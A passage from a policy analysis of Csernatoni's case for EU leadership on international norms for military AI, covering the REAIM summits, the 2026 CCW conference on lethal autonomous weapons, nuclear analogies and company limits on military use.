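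Parliament went further on EU rules than Csernatoni had in 2024. It asked the Commission for a binding framework for military drone operations, for both national defence planning and EU missions, that would clarify certification, rules of engagement and ethical safeguards. It also proposed a framework for the responsible use of technology in EU missions, covering harm to civilians and accountability, with advice from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The resolution is not binding, and in its preamble Parliament insists on full respect for national sovereignty in defence. A government could cite this to refuse common rules of engagement.

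## Whether the EU can lead on international norms

National control over armed forces limits what the EU can do internally, but Csernatoni wants it to promote international norms for military AI through the UN and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). She also asks the EU to align its rules with those of partner states and companies, use the AI Act to win over other governments, and adopt a strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which the European Parliament had called for in January 2021.

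The prohibition is the most definite of these demands, and EU diplomats have not gone that far. In the 2025 *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly 1st Committee*, they supported a "two-tier approach", which usually means banning weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulating the rest.

The AI Act is less useful for setting international norms on military AI than on civilian AI. Foreign companies follow EU product rules because they want European customers. The Chinese army can buy targeting software from a Chinese company without any access to the European market, so the Act could influence the army only by example.

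### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Csernatoni considers several ideas based on nuclear history. OpenAI called for an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear activities, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the proposal. She sees some merit, in theory, in a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which could stigmatise governments that seek an advantage from dangerous military AI. She is more doubtful about an AI safety programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. American limits on exports of advanced chips to China also resemble nuclear controls, but she finds it unclear whether they serve American security, international peace or both.

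She thinks the nuclear analogy is weak mainly because AI is easy to copy and its civilian and military uses are hard to separate. The first reason is convincing. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and which inspectors can measure, whereas a trained model is a file. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but the same chips can run a chatbot or a targeting program, and restricting them does not stop anyone from copying a finished model.

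The second reason needs some qualification because, as Pearson points out in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, nuclear technology is dual-use too. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while no similar measurement would show them what a government will use an AI model for.

Both reasons are stronger objections to controlling who has the technology than to restricting what armies may do with it. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. Csernatoni does not discuss this protocol, though it is a closer precedent for a ban on LAWS than anything in nuclear arms control. The precedent is limited because a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one whose operator chose the target.

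### Three initiatives from 2023

Csernatoni compares three diplomatic efforts from the year before her paper.

| Initiative | Who led it | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | The Netherlands, with South Korea | Military AI in general | Voluntary "Call to Action" |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, February 2023 | United States | Military AI and autonomy | Voluntary commitments by endorsing states |
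| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2023 | Austria | Mainly LAWS | Resolution without binding force |

She finds all three too limited in ambition and scope to produce a global system of rules, and describes them as mainly non-binding coalitions of the willing. She prefers REAIM, which is less politicised and includes participants from outside government. She writes that the United States launched its declaration with China in mind and tried to define irresponsible behaviour from the top down.

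She is right about their legal force, but the UN resolution does not fit her description of a coalition of the willing. Every UN member could vote on it, and it asked Guterres to collect governments' views on LAWS. He wanted a treaty by 2026 to ban LAWS that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

She also needs a reason to think that more EU effort would produce stronger commitments, because she wants the EU to work through REAIM and the UN, the same platforms whose results she finds weak. EU members already led two of the three initiatives, each acting in its own name.

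### Falling support for REAIM

The REAIM summits are the simplest test of whether a coalition is growing. The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. The figure for the third is the number of states listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

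| Summit | States endorsing the final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the document at first. The number rose to 40 by 26 February and later to 45, still well below the Seoul total. The American refusal is one possible cause. RSIS also mentions the summit's postponement from 2025, worsening relations between China and the United States, and transatlantic disputes over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

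The summit's document, "Pathways to Action", was also modest. An expert commission set up through REAIM had made five core recommendations in September 2025, and RSIS finds only two of them in the text. Those two concern respect for international law and ethical principles, and national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. States left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

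The last omission would be hard for the EU to correct. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. France was among them, so the EU lacks a common position on what is perhaps the most dangerous use of military AI.

Of the 45 endorsers, 22 are EU members. Nine more, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine, belong to the Council of Europe, the wider human rights organisation. Only 14 come from elsewhere, including Japan, Kenya, Pakistan and South Korea. The coalition is real, but much more European than the inclusive global framework Csernatoni calls for.

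The EU did not even get all its own members to endorse the A Coruña document. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are missing from Spain's list of endorsers, which includes no reasons. Fear of Russia is a plausible explanation for some of the absences. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have also withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the Russian threat. But Finland, which has the EU's longest border with Russia, left the mine treaty too and still endorsed the document. Endorsing it would have committed the five to little, since it isn't binding.

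### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its expert group, under a Dutch chair, agreed in September 2026 on elements for a future instrument. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) describes this as a possible route to global rules.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the experts' recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons systems. States should use these weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, area and duration of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on what to prohibit.

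Support for going further had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026 a General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

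Some EU members wanted to move faster than others. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027, which would bind the states that joined it. The United States instead proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

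The EU needed months to prepare a common position. The drafting record of the Council of the EU's *Initial draft Council Conclusions on the Seventh Review Conference* (2026) runs from May to late September. In that time, 12 governments sent comments and officials circulated seven revised versions. The drafts are restricted, so the record doesn't show what the members disagreed about.

The EU was only an observer at the conference, although all 27 of its members are parties. It can make statements but cannot block a decision. The week before, Russia held up two related meetings by demanding limits on when observers could speak. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), the demand was aimed at the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called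 the Russian conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to the conditions.

Russia then blocked the agenda of the main conference, and delegates never adopted one. The EU had good reason to condemn the invasion, and Russia might have found another pretext. Still, the dispute shows that the EU would struggle to act as a neutral convener in a forum where Russia has a veto.

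Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but they did not get one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

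Under the mandate that states finally adopted on 21 November, experts will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. They will recommend whether the result should be binding. This is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, while this one covers the instrument itself. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

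Guterres's 2026 target was still missed. The EU had set an easier test in its 2025 statement, which said it expected the CCW to deliver "concrete results by the end of 2026". A mandate to continue drafting barely meets that test, with the main legal question still unresolved.

### What companies can promise

Csernatoni wants the EU to work with companies as well as states. She cites OpenAI's removal of its ban on military uses, which came while the company was calling for more oversight of military AI. The change was narrower than she suggests, because the new policy still told users not to develop or use weapons and so mainly opened up other military work. But OpenAI did not need any government's permission to make the change.

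Two years later, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, insisted on guardrails against their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. In *The Fog of AI War*, Csernatoni takes this to mean that the US government sees ethical limits on military AI as obstacles to innovation.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under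 a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The OpenAI case supports Csernatoni's view that companies' limits are fragile when no law requires them. The Anthropic case adds a problem she did not foresee in 2024: a company's own government may punish it for keeping its limits. An agreement between the EU and an American AI company would therefore depend on the US government allowing the company to honor it.

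The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A European defence ministry could say the same of any American supplier. European governments could require such limits in defence contracts, which would reward the companies that keep them.

### Whether the American withdrawal gives Europe an opening

The main objection to Csernatoni's claim is that the EU left military AI out of its own law and relies on American models, so it has little basis for leading on international norms. Pearson, writing for the European think tank ECDPM, adds that Europe risks "strategic dependency or technological marginalisation" and that agreements may have little effect if the strongest powers ignore them.

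The charge of inconsistency is the weaker part of the objection. EU legislators justified the exclusion partly by pointing to international law, and if they meant it, they have more reason to seek international rules. The stronger part is that the exclusion leaves the EU without a tested system of rules for armed forces to show other governments, although it can point to the European Defence Fund's funding condition on autonomous weapons.

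Dependence on foreign models is a harder objection to answer, because a government may not know how those models work and may lose access to them if it insists on conditions the supplier's government dislikes. Such a government can still refuse to use a weapon, so dependence does not rule out a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Dependence is a bigger obstacle to the detailed rules on testing and oversight that Csernatoni wants for other military AI.

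She replied in 2026 that the United States has abandoned leadership on responsible military AI, which creates "both a responsibility and an opportunity for Europe". She thinks Europe's advantage is in building legal accountability and human judgement into systems before armies field them. Her reason for expecting Europe to lead has changed. In 2024 she described the EU as "uniquely placed" because of the AI Act, but by 2026 she wrote that it "may be uniquely positioned" because the United States has given up the role. The second claim is more cautious and fits events better, although the US withdrawal does not in itself make the EU able to lead.

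So far the evidence is mixed. REAIM lost endorsers when the United States stayed away, and the EU did not make up for the loss. In Geneva, however, about 100 states wanted binding rules despite American and Russian opposition. That was enough support for a treaty, but the forum does not decide by majority vote.

Governments could negotiate outside the CCW. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modelled partly on the 1997 mine ban. Governments negotiated that treaty outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. It still bound its members and made mines harder to defend politically, but recent withdrawals show how quickly governments can change their minds when they feel threatened.

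This would be a serious opportunity for Europe, but the EU would have to change its policy to use it. In its 2025 statement, the EU called the CCW "the relevant international forum" for LAWS, which in practice leaves Russia and the United States with a veto. To back a treaty process outside the CCW, the EU would also need the support of members on its eastern border, some of which did not endorse even the voluntary text at A Coruña. Austria, Belgium and Ireland could start such a process without waiting for the other 24 members. That would be European leadership, but Csernatoni asked for the EU to lead as a bloc.
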